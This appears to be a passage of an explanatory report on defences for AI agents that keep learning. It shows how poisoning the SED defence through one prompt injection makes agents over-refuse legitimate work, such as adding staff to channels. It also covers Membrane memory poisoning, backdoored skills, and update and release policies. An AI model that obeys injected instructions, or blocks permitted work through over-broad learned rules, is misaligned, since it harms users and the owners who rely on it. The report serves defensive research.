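The poisoned SED still stopped the injection in all 60 trials, while the agent without SED had followed it in all six. The injection's true success rate against the poisoned SED could still be as high as about 5%, so these trials don't rule out a slight weakening of the defence. But the main effect was clearly over-refusal. An office using this agent might notice only that it had become unreliable at adding new staff to channels.

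In a second batch of ten poisoned runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 36% in the first. The researchers used the same settings both times, but the hosted models' answers vary from run to run. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (24–50% for the first batch and 38–65% for the second), so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the agent failed at least one legitimate task in each of the 20 poisoned runs.

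One successful attack was enough, and repeating it did not make the policy broader. When Noor and Jiang let SED keep handling legitimate requests, the success rate recovered to about 60–65%, but the policy stayed in memory and the agent still had trouble with requests to add several people at once. An owner can't rely on normal use to repair the damage, so someone would have to find the policy and delete or rewrite it.

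### Which agents are vulnerable

This attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. If it refuses, there is no harmful episode for SED to learn from. Noor and Jiang tested five models, without SED, on an injection in Slack and another in a banking simulation. The table shows how often each model obeyed:

| Model | Add an outsider to a channel | Add a payee |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
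| gpt-oss-120b | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | No count given | 0 of 16, in a different banking test |

The last three models resisted these injections, but they may still be vulnerable to others. Eight failures in eight trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 30%. SED's developers found that Kimi K3 without a defence obeyed hidden instructions in 26–41% of tests, depending on which of three other simulated workplaces they used. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and could probably also get an agent based on Kimi K3 to produce the harmful episode that starts the poisoning.

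Noor and Jiang also poisoned SED with gpt-oss-120b as the agent. The agent completed 44% of the legitimate tasks, and results varied more because SED sometimes wrote a suitably narrow policy. They counted only two tasks that this model completes reliably, to exclude failures unrelated to poisoning. Ten runs of two tasks make 20 trials, but 44% of 20 is not a whole number, so it is unclear how many trials the figure covers. The result supports the claim that the attack works on more than one model, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

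### Five failed attempts to weaken SED

Noor and Jiang also tried to corrupt SED more directly, and all five attempts failed:

| Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|
| Get the attacker's instruction stored inside a policy | SED wrote a rule against the attack instead of copying its text |
| Crowd out a useful policy with many other memories | SED chooses policies by relevance, so the useful one still ranked near the top |
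| Add related policies that SED might combine into an unsafe one | SED kept or strengthened its protection |
| Put false reports of a successful attack in a tool's output | The judge looked at what the agent had done and believed none of the ten reports |
| Split a harmful act into steps that look harmless | The judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases |

If it had worked, the fourth attempt would have been an especially easy way to cause over-refusal, because the attacker would not have needed the agent to obey an injection. Ten cases are too few to rule the method out, since one that worked a quarter of the time would still fail all ten times in about 6% of such tests. Three cases are even weaker evidence. The researchers give no counts for the first three attempts.

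SED's design probably makes it easier for attackers to cause over-refusal than to make the agent too permissive. SED learns only from episodes that the judge labels harmful, and each of these normally leads to another restriction. An attacker who wants more restrictions can therefore use the process as it stands, while one who wants fewer has to fool the judge, damage an existing policy or keep it from reaching the agent.

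### Wrong lessons without an attacker

SED can also learn over-broad policies without being attacked. Noor and Jiang found that the judge sometimes reported harm when the agent had added a colleague to a channel, summarised a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it, or made a legitimate change to a record. SED could then write a policy against such work. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

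SED's developers saw the same problem in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks. Some harmless tasks involve a step that looks suspicious by itself, such as paying an investigator through an anonymous website. The judge marked these tasks as harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar tasks. The average score on harmless tasks was 66.9% without policies, 64.7% with a fixed set of policies learned from harmful tasks, and 63.1% when SED kept learning while it handled the harmless ones.

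Small average losses like these can hide a serious failure in one part of an agent's work. If invitations make up 3% of an agent's tasks and a bad policy blocks all of them, overall success falls by only three percentage points, but the agent becomes useless to the staff who manage invitations.

### Teaching a defence what to allow

A defence may learn a more precise rule from an attack paired with a legitimate request. Each memory entry in the *Membrane* guardrail (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes when to block a request and when to allow one that looks similar. For the bank, an entry might block a transfer requested only in an email but allow the same transfer when the customer requests it.

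Membrane learns from pairs of harmful and harmless requests. A language model compares the guardrail's decisions with the correct ones and chooses whether to create, update or delete an entry. Another model writes the entry, and ordinary code rejects it if it has the wrong format or duplicates an existing one. When a new request arrives, Membrane retrieves similar entries, discards those that don't apply, and uses the rest to judge the request.

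The pairs appear to matter a great deal. When Choi and colleagues removed this paired learning, false refusals rose from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm and from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests to which they had added harmless counterparts. The attack success rate also rose slightly on both, so paired learning had not reduced false refusals by weakening protection. However, the researchers supplied the harmless counterparts in these tests, and in real use a person or another model would have to write them.

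Noor and Jiang adapted the idea for SED by giving the model that writes policies one legitimate example, chosen by hand, along with the harmful episode. They also built an automatic check of each new policy's breadth, which works as follows:

1. A language model writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action as the attack, using new names and channels.
2. A program checks whether the policy restricts an action, such as inviting someone, without considering who asked for it. A model also checks whether the policy would block any of the eight requests.
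3. If the policy is too broad, SED rewrites it to allow requests that come directly from the user. It can try this twice.
4. SED stores a rewritten policy if it passes the check and still detects the original attack. If neither attempt passes, SED stores the narrowest version that detects the attack and records the problem.

The table shows the share of legitimate tasks completed under each approach. None of the 60 injection trials succeeded with either remedy on either model.

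| | Nemotron | Nemotron runs with a failed task | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned SED | 52% | 10 of 10 | 44% |
| With one legitimate example | 82% | 7 of 10 | 72% |
| With the breadth check | 88% | 5 of 10 | 60% |
| Without poisoning | 100% | 0 of 10 | 100% |

Each remedy recovered more than half, but not all, of the lost tasks on Nemotron. The breadth check did better on one model and the legitimate example on the other, so the results don't show that either is better in general. The check's practical advantage is that nobody has to choose an example by hand.

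With one legitimate example as the remedy, the agent running on Nemotron failed nine of 50 tasks, and seven of those were requests to add several people at once. SED apparently did not learn from the example that such requests could be legitimate. With the breadth check instead, the agent failed six tasks, and only two were requests of this kind.

That comparison may favour the check. Its eight requests include adding one person, adding several people, and inviting insiders or outsiders, which closely match the tasks in the evaluation. The model that wrote the requests never saw those tasks, but the researchers chose the categories. An owner who doesn't know which part of the agent's work an attacker will target might choose less suitable categories.

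Of the 25 proposed policies, the check found 15 already narrow enough, narrowed another nine and failed on one. But the agent sometimes refused legitimate requests that the policy clearly allowed, probably because they resembled the attack. Checking a policy's text can't reveal this mistake, so Noor and Jiang suggest also testing how a new policy changes the agent's behaviour before storing the policy permanently.

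A release gate needs to test legitimate requests that resemble the attack, because tests on everyday requests would probably miss the problem. The poisoned agent, for example, still completed every unrelated task. If invitations made up 2% of legitimate texts, a rule that blocked every invitation would have a 99.6% chance of passing the five-text check in Liang and colleagues' CAITLYN.

### What happened when researchers poisoned Membrane

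Choi and colleagues tested two attacks in which the attacker could falsify the feedback that Membrane learns from, but could not see or edit its memory. One attack presented harmless requests as harmful, to make Membrane block legitimate users. The other presented harmful requests as harmless, to make it tolerate attacks. The researchers set the share of poisoned data at 10% and then 20%:

| Attack | Measure | Clean | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
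|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless presented as harmful | False refusals | 10.8% | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Harmful presented as harmless | Attack success rate | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Harmful presented as harmless | False refusals | 5.0% | 4.2% | 9.2% |

The rises from 2.1% to 2.5% and from 10.8% to 15.4% came from separate attacks, although Noor and Jiang quote them as if one attack had caused both. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 240 requests of each kind. If so, the attack meant to make the defence more tolerant led it to let through one more harmful request and wrongly refuse ten more legitimate ones. That attack therefore did more to block legitimate users than to help attackers, although differences this small could partly be chance.

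The poisoned entries had little influence because Membrane seldom used them. They appeared in 2.3–7.5% of its memory searches, and the next step discarded at least a third of the poisoned entries found.

An attacker who could write entries directly into the memory did more damage. With 20% of the entries poisoned, false refusals rose from 10.8% to 32.1%, while the attack success rate never exceeded 2.5%. Choi and colleagues then reduced the weight of entries from unverified sources to a tenth of normal in memory searches. False refusals returned to 10.8% because Membrane no longer retrieved any poisoned entries.

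With this remedy, the defence ignores new entries until someone has verified them. Choi and colleagues tested it only on entries the attacker had written directly into the memory. It might not stop Noor and Jiang's attack, in which the defence itself writes the bad policy through its normal learning process. The defence could treat those policies as unverified too, but then it could not use its own lessons until somebody reviewed them.

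Storing what to allow may also give attackers a new way in. An attacker could try to write an entry that looks like a sensible restriction but contains exceptions that allow the intended attack. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the guardrail's instructions and exploited its exceptions in this way.

### Rules shared between customers

A poisoned rule can do more harm when many organisations use the same library, which CAITLYN's users can do by turning sharing on. Liang and colleagues warn that an attacker could pose as an ordinary participant and contribute invented attacks or faulty rules. These could cause false positives or create the same gap in every installation that adopts them.

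A shared rule therefore has to pass an independent automatic review and tests on the recipient's system, as well as the human review. Liang and colleagues did not test these safeguards with poisoned contributions. They acknowledge that a plausible poisoned contribution could still get past the reviewers, and that someone who took over an operator's account could bypass the whole process.

A defence can have a similar weakness without any formal sharing. StackOne's filter and the loop in Morgan Stanley's patent both collect new attacks from public sites, many of which let anyone publish. GuardrailAgent took in a harmless request for a travel plan from a public collection of jailbreaks, apparently by accident. An attacker could publish such mislabelled examples on purpose and wait for several defences to collect them.

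### How far the results apply to other systems

Noor and Jiang tested one defence, used the same model for all its judging and writing, and targeted one kind of legitimate task, so their percentages can't be used to predict how much another system would lose. Other defences probably make the same mistake of turning a single attack into an over-broad rule. SISF, for example, doesn't test its rules on legitimate requests, so an attacker could try to provoke many over-broad ones, though Slater did not test this.

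Sangfor's guardrail should be harder to poison in this way, because staff confirm each threat and the training data includes legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. It is less clear what would happen if an attacker fed those staff misleading reports over several weeks.

Agents that learn to do their ordinary work can also draw lessons that are too general. *OEP* (2026) describes an attack that gives an agent experiences that are correct in unusual cases, so that it forms rules that fail elsewhere. The attack succeeded more than half the time with GPT-4o in each area tested. The attacker didn't need false information or special access.

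We can learn less about other systems from the failed attempts to weaken SED. Noor and Jiang describe two studies, TBA and SkillPoison, in which attackers influenced the reusable skills an agent learned from its tasks. In TBA, the agent behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared, then did what the attacker wanted. In SkillPoison, the agent learned a useful skill without the conditions that made it safe, and later applied it where it did harm. Attackers can therefore teach some learning agents to take harmful actions as well as to refuse legitimate ones.

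The difference may arise because SED turns harmful episodes into restrictions, whereas these agents learn useful actions from experience. If a defence relaxed its rules whenever customers complained about refusals, fraudsters could weaken it by complaining too.

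## How fast should a defence update, and who should approve the change?

An attack keeps working while the defence's owner checks the update that would stop it. But an unchecked update can also do harm, as the over-broad policy did when it stopped an office agent from adding staff to channels. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how many attacks succeed during the delay and how much damage a bad update could do.

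### What a delay costs

A simple formula gives the number of successful attacks before the defence catches up:

successful attacks = attempts per day × success rate × days until protected

The number of days until customers are protected is the sum of four delays. The discovery delay runs from the first successful attack until the owner notices it. The confirmation delay then lasts until the owner decides that the failure is real, the update delay until a new filter or rule is ready, and the release delay until that filter or rule protects customers.

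Suppose people try rhymed requests for share tips on the bank's chatbot 50 times a day, and 60% of the attempts work. That makes 30 successful attacks a day. The table assumes that the bank releases each update as soon as it is ready:

| Discovery | Confirmation and update | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 90 hours | About 262 |
| 5 days | 16 hours | 170 |
| 1 day | 90 hours | About 142 |
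| 1 day | 16 hours | 50 |

If the bank takes five days to notice the attacks, cutting the update time from 90 hours to 16, an 82% reduction, prevents only 35% of the successful attacks, because 150 of them happen before the bank notices. Noticing four days earlier prevents 46%, even with the 90-hour update.

A fast update helps more when an attack is spreading. If attempts start at 50 a day and double every two days, and discovery takes five days, the total is about 1,710 with the slow update and 530 with the fast one, or 69% less. The formula also assumes that the update stops the attack completely. If it stops only 90%, three attacks a day continue to succeed.

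### How long Sangfor's updates take

The 90 and 16 hours in this example come from Sangfor, whose SESG system retrains a guardrail on attacks it missed. Ming and colleagues give these approximate times for one round:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and describe it | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 examples | 5 hours |
| SESG checks the examples and selects from them | 3 hours |
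| SESG trains the new filter on eight graphics processors | 6 hours |
| Total | 16 hours |

The two published rounds that needed an extra repair took about 24 hours each, eight more than the rounds that didn't. Sangfor's staff usually needed several rounds of labelling and retraining to do the work by hand, which took 40–90 hours per threat. Ming and colleagues write that SESG needs roughly a fifth of the time. That fits a comparison of 16 hours with 90, but a 24-hour round takes 60% as long as 40 hours of manual work.

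These times don't include the time it takes to discover an attack. SESG's search for new harmful subjects, for example, alerts staff only once it has found 30 similar conversations. An attack used 50 times a day could reach that number in about 14 hours, but one used twice a day would need 15 days. A patient attacker could stay below the threshold for weeks unless a customer reported the problem.

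The bank's totals also leave out the time needed for a release review. Ming and colleagues write that the pace of updates now depends on how quickly new threats surface and pass a release review, but they don't report how long that review takes. If it took a day, the totals would rise from 262 to 292 with the slow update and from 170 to 200 with the fast one.

The 40–90 hours may understate the old delay. The paper plots them as wall-clock time, which would be under four days, but it also describes the manual process as taking up to a couple of weeks. The longer period may include discovery and release, or the hours may be working hours. Ninety working hours is more than 11 working days, or about 15 days with weekends. With that delay, the bank would have about 600 successful attacks under the slow update, and the faster update would prevent 72% of them instead of 35%.

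### Why Sangfor keeps a person at the start

Ming and colleagues could let SESG start a round by itself, but they deliberately keep human confirmation because, they argue, it keeps the evidence clean and makes the loop hard to poison. Staff decide whether a group of unusual conversations is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

Staff also write a description of which requests count as harmful. For gambling, a request counted as harmful if it helped or encouraged someone to gamble, but not if it only discussed or discouraged gambling. A mistake in this description could spread to thousands of examples, so writing it is worth two hours of human work.

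Their argument is plausible, but they did not compare rounds with and without confirmation, or try to poison either version. Confirmation also can't catch every wrong lesson. When Noor and Jiang poisoned SED, the attack was real, so a person who only confirmed it would have let the over-broad policy through. To catch the policy, someone would have had to define its limits or review it once it was written.

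In the bank's case, 2.5 more attacks succeed during the two hours of confirmation. Far more can succeed before anyone starts. If the alert arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 8 a.m. on Monday, about 78 more attacks succeed in the meantime.

### Rapid Response and learning from one example

The idea of letting some attacks through and then reacting quickly is older than SESG. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as an alternative to building a defence that no jailbreak can beat. The paper introduced a benchmark with six jailbreak methods and three models, each protected by the guardrail Llama Guard 2.

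The researchers gave the defence one or more successful examples of each attack method. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per method, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defence learned from those. The researchers tested it on new attacks that used the same methods and on altered versions of the methods, such as encoding requests with a different code.

Retraining the guardrail worked best. After one example of each method, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the familiar forms and 93.6% on the altered ones. Without the variations, about 12% of attacks across both tests succeeded, compared with 1.3% when the model wrote 1,000 variations per method.

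The benchmark also compares retraining with learned rules on the same failures, which Slater's and CAITLYN's experiments did not. Text patterns written by a language model cut the success rate of familiar attacks at least fifteenfold after one example per method, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered forms than the retrained guardrail did. This supports using text patterns against attacks that people copy word for word, and retraining against attacks that they keep changing.

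The retrained guardrail refused few additional legitimate requests, but the legitimate requests used to train and test it came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail may have partly adjusted to that collection, so it might refuse more legitimate requests from other sources.

The benchmark measures speed by the number of examples, not hours. It assumes the owner can detect harmful answers after sending them, but does not measure how long that takes. The researchers also prepared the altered attacks in advance. They warn that attackers who know how the defence learns could design attacks around it.

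Peng and colleagues recommend rapid response mainly when each failure does little harm, so that the owner has time to repair the defence. If one answer could cause a disaster, even a fast update may come too late. About 30 attacks on the bank succeed on the first day, whether the later update takes 16 hours or 90.

Later production systems such as SESG added steps around the learning, including human confirmation and a release gate.

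### Temporary rules while a model retrains

Cisco's system, which Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model*, describe, also covers discovery and release. Every night, software collects research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports from the previous 24 hours. It gives each reported threat a priority from 0 to 5:

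P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) ÷ 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the affected models, S the credibility of the source, and E a score for how easy the attack is to carry out and how readily Cisco can build a defence. If T is 4, M is 3 and E is 5, a threat from a source with a credibility of 4 has a priority of (4 + 1.5 + 4 + 2.5) ÷ 3 = 4. If the source's credibility is 1, the priority falls to 3.

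Cisco gives a source's credibility as much weight as the technique it reports. This could make it harder for an attacker to get Cisco's attention by posting an invented threat on an unknown website. But Cisco also gives a lower score to papers that have not been peer reviewed, so a serious new attack that first appears in one might wait longer. Analysts review everything that scores above a threshold, and a language model drafts the first report.

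An analyst writes a signature, a rule that looks for particular combinations of text, for attacks that follow a recognisable pattern. Cisco can release signatures quickly, while a new model goes through several days or weeks of checks. The signature provides some protection in the meantime, and the same attack is also used as training data for the next model.

An incomplete temporary rule can still help. Suppose the bank releases a rule four hours after discovering the rhymes, and it stops half of the attacks until the retrained filter arrives at 90 hours. The number of successful attacks falls from about 262 to 209. The 16-hour update reduces it further, to 170, and the bank could use a temporary rule with that too.

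Swanda and colleagues don't report how long Cisco takes to respond or how much the attack success rate falls. Their paper is a useful description of working practice, but it isn't evidence that the system stops more attacks than a slower one would.

### What a release gate should test

A regression test checks that an update has not broken something that worked before. SESG's gate does this for earlier threats. Cisco also runs new signatures on its stored prompts and inspects the differences between the old and new verdicts. If an update changes 200 verdicts out of a million, staff need to read only those 200.

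A false-positive budget limits the share of legitimate requests a defence may block. To be 95% confident that a filter meets a budget of 0.1%, the owner needs to test it on about 3,000 legitimate requests without a single false positive. This is because a filter that blocks exactly 0.1% of legitimate requests would have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing that test.

The labels also have to be accurate. If 1% of those 3,000 requests are mislabelled attacks, a good filter will block about 30 of them and appear to fail. Swanda and colleagues warn that a test can't work if its labelling errors exceed the false positive rate the owner wants.

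The budget for wrongly blocked requests should cover all updates together, because if each update may add 0.05 percentage points, 20 updates can add a full point. For a service with 999,000 legitimate requests a day, that is 9,990 more blocked each day. The test should also include legitimate requests that resemble the attack, as in Noor and Jiang's breadth check on new policies.

In a shadow trial, the new version checks live requests alongside the current one, but only the current version's verdicts take effect. The trial shows the owner which requests the new version would have blocked, and it inconveniences no one. The attack still works during the trial, so the trial should last only as long as it takes to collect enough requests.

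How long a trial of a new filter should last depends on the size of the service. At a million requests a day, an hour's trial covers about 41,700 requests. If the new filter's false positive rate is 0.1 percentage points higher, it will wrongly block about 42 more of them, which should be enough to notice. If 30 attacks succeed each day, about one will succeed during that hour. A service with 10,000 requests a day would need about four days to see the same 42 errors, and at the same rate about 125 attacks would succeed in that time. A small service may do better to test the filter on stored requests.

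The owner can then release the update in stages, starting with a small group of customers and moving to larger ones if nothing goes wrong. If something does, the owner can roll back to the previous version. Cisco never alters a released version. It runs the new version alongside the old one and moves customers over gradually, so it can move them back if needed.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike skipped some of these steps when it sent out a fast update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. The update was faulty and crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget. The outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

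The update contained rules for detecting new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the fault to a mismatch between the rules, which could examine 21 pieces of information, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules and the 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st position, so they never made the software read the missing item.

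One of the rules released on 19 July required a particular value in that position. The program that checked updates before release was written on the mistaken assumption that the software would supply all 21 items, so it approved the rule. When the software tried to read the 21st item, it read past the end of its data and crashed. Because the software ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

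According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but rapid updates like this one had neither safeguard. The company also trusted the new rules partly because four earlier releases of the same type had worked.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the computers that had already crashed. About 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases and more tests for rapid updates, and it lets customers decide when and where to install them. If it had started with 1% of computers and stopped when they crashed, roughly 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

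CrowdStrike's engineers develop such rules, so the outage was not caused by a defence that learned something harmful by itself. A chatbot's guardrail also usually runs on servers that its owner or vendor controls, where restoring an old version is much easier than repairing millions of computers. But a vendor that sends every learned rule to all its customers at once takes a similar risk, because one bad rule could block legitimate requests at all of them.

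### When approval is worth the delay

The case for full automation is that attackers use software too. The automated attacker in Nasr and colleagues' tests typically beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's defences in fewer than 50 queries, which a program can send before a person has read the first alert. Staff are also scarce. Sangfor's team could have manually handled only about half of the 15 threats that came up in two months.

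SESG's timing weakens this case where a system retrains a model. A round would still take 14 hours without the two hours of confirmation. Confirming 15 threats a month at two hours each would also take only 30 hours. At 100 threats a month, confirmation would take 200 hours, more than one person's full-time job, and the argument from scarce staff would be much stronger.

For learned rules, approval makes up a larger part of the delay. SISF writes a rule in about two seconds, so a two-hour wait for approval would make up almost all of the delay. But SISF needs a reviewer more than a system with a good release gate does.

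An owner can compare the two risks. Approval is worth the delay if:

q × r × H > N × h

Here q is the chance that an update is faulty, r is the chance that the reviewer notices, and H is the harm a faulty update would cause. N is the number of attacks that succeed during the review, and h is the harm from each. The owner's staff costs also belong on the right-hand side.

Suppose each successful attack costs the bank $200. A two-hour review that lets through 2.5 more attacks then costs $500. If 5% of updates are faulty and the reviewer catches half of those, requiring approval is worthwhile when a faulty update would cost more than $500 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5) = $20,000. A bad filter could easily cost a large bank that much. If the bank faced 5,000 attempts a day instead of 50, the threshold would rise to $2 million, and the bank might reasonably release the update first and review it afterwards.

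The calculation depends heavily on r. A reviewer who glances at 100 text patterns a day may notice very few faults, in which case approval adds little except delay. Reviewers probably notice more faults if they see the requests whose verdicts would change, as Cisco's staff do, instead of only the rule itself.

The bank could let the loop impose a narrow block immediately, provided that the block expires after a day, or sooner if it exceeds its false-positive budget. A person would approve anything permanent or broad. The bank should also require approval for any update that allows requests it used to block, because an attacker who poisons the loop would gain most from such an update.

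### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, including some that keep learning after release. According to the National Law Review, high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A chatbot that answers questions about bank cards would probably not be high-risk, but a system that decides whether customers qualify for a loan probably would be. The rules could cover a guardrail that is part of such a system.

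These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. If a system keeps learning, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence what it learns later. This duty could apply to a loop that trains on its own judge's mistakes. The provider must also take appropriate measures against attacks such as poisoning and evasion.

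Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, which checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements. For credit assessment and most other listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial when the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* describes this learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions.

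The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the *Article 43* page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act still shows the earlier wording, with a warning that it is out of date. Providers should check the exception against the amended text before relying on it.

It is unclear how the exception applies to a self-improving guardrail. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) lists new filters, guardrails and safety thresholds among the changes that could affect a system's compliance. It argues that changes from continued learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. CERRE is a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

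A bank could record in advance which parts of its guardrail may change, how many legitimate requests it may block and which tests each update must pass. But it can't list attacks that nobody has invented yet. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which may clarify whether describing the update process and its limits is enough. The exception itself doesn't require a person to approve each update.

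Even a planned update can have effects outside the part that changed. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. Updating the first system can make the second less reliable, even though the second hasn't changed. Similarly, a guardrail that started blocking loan applications written in one language would change who gets credit, even if the model that scores the applications stayed the same.

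Under the Act, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version and takes on the provider's responsibilities. If the bank replaced the guardrail in a credit system it had bought, and that counted as a substantial modification, the bank would have to arrange the new conformity assessment itself.
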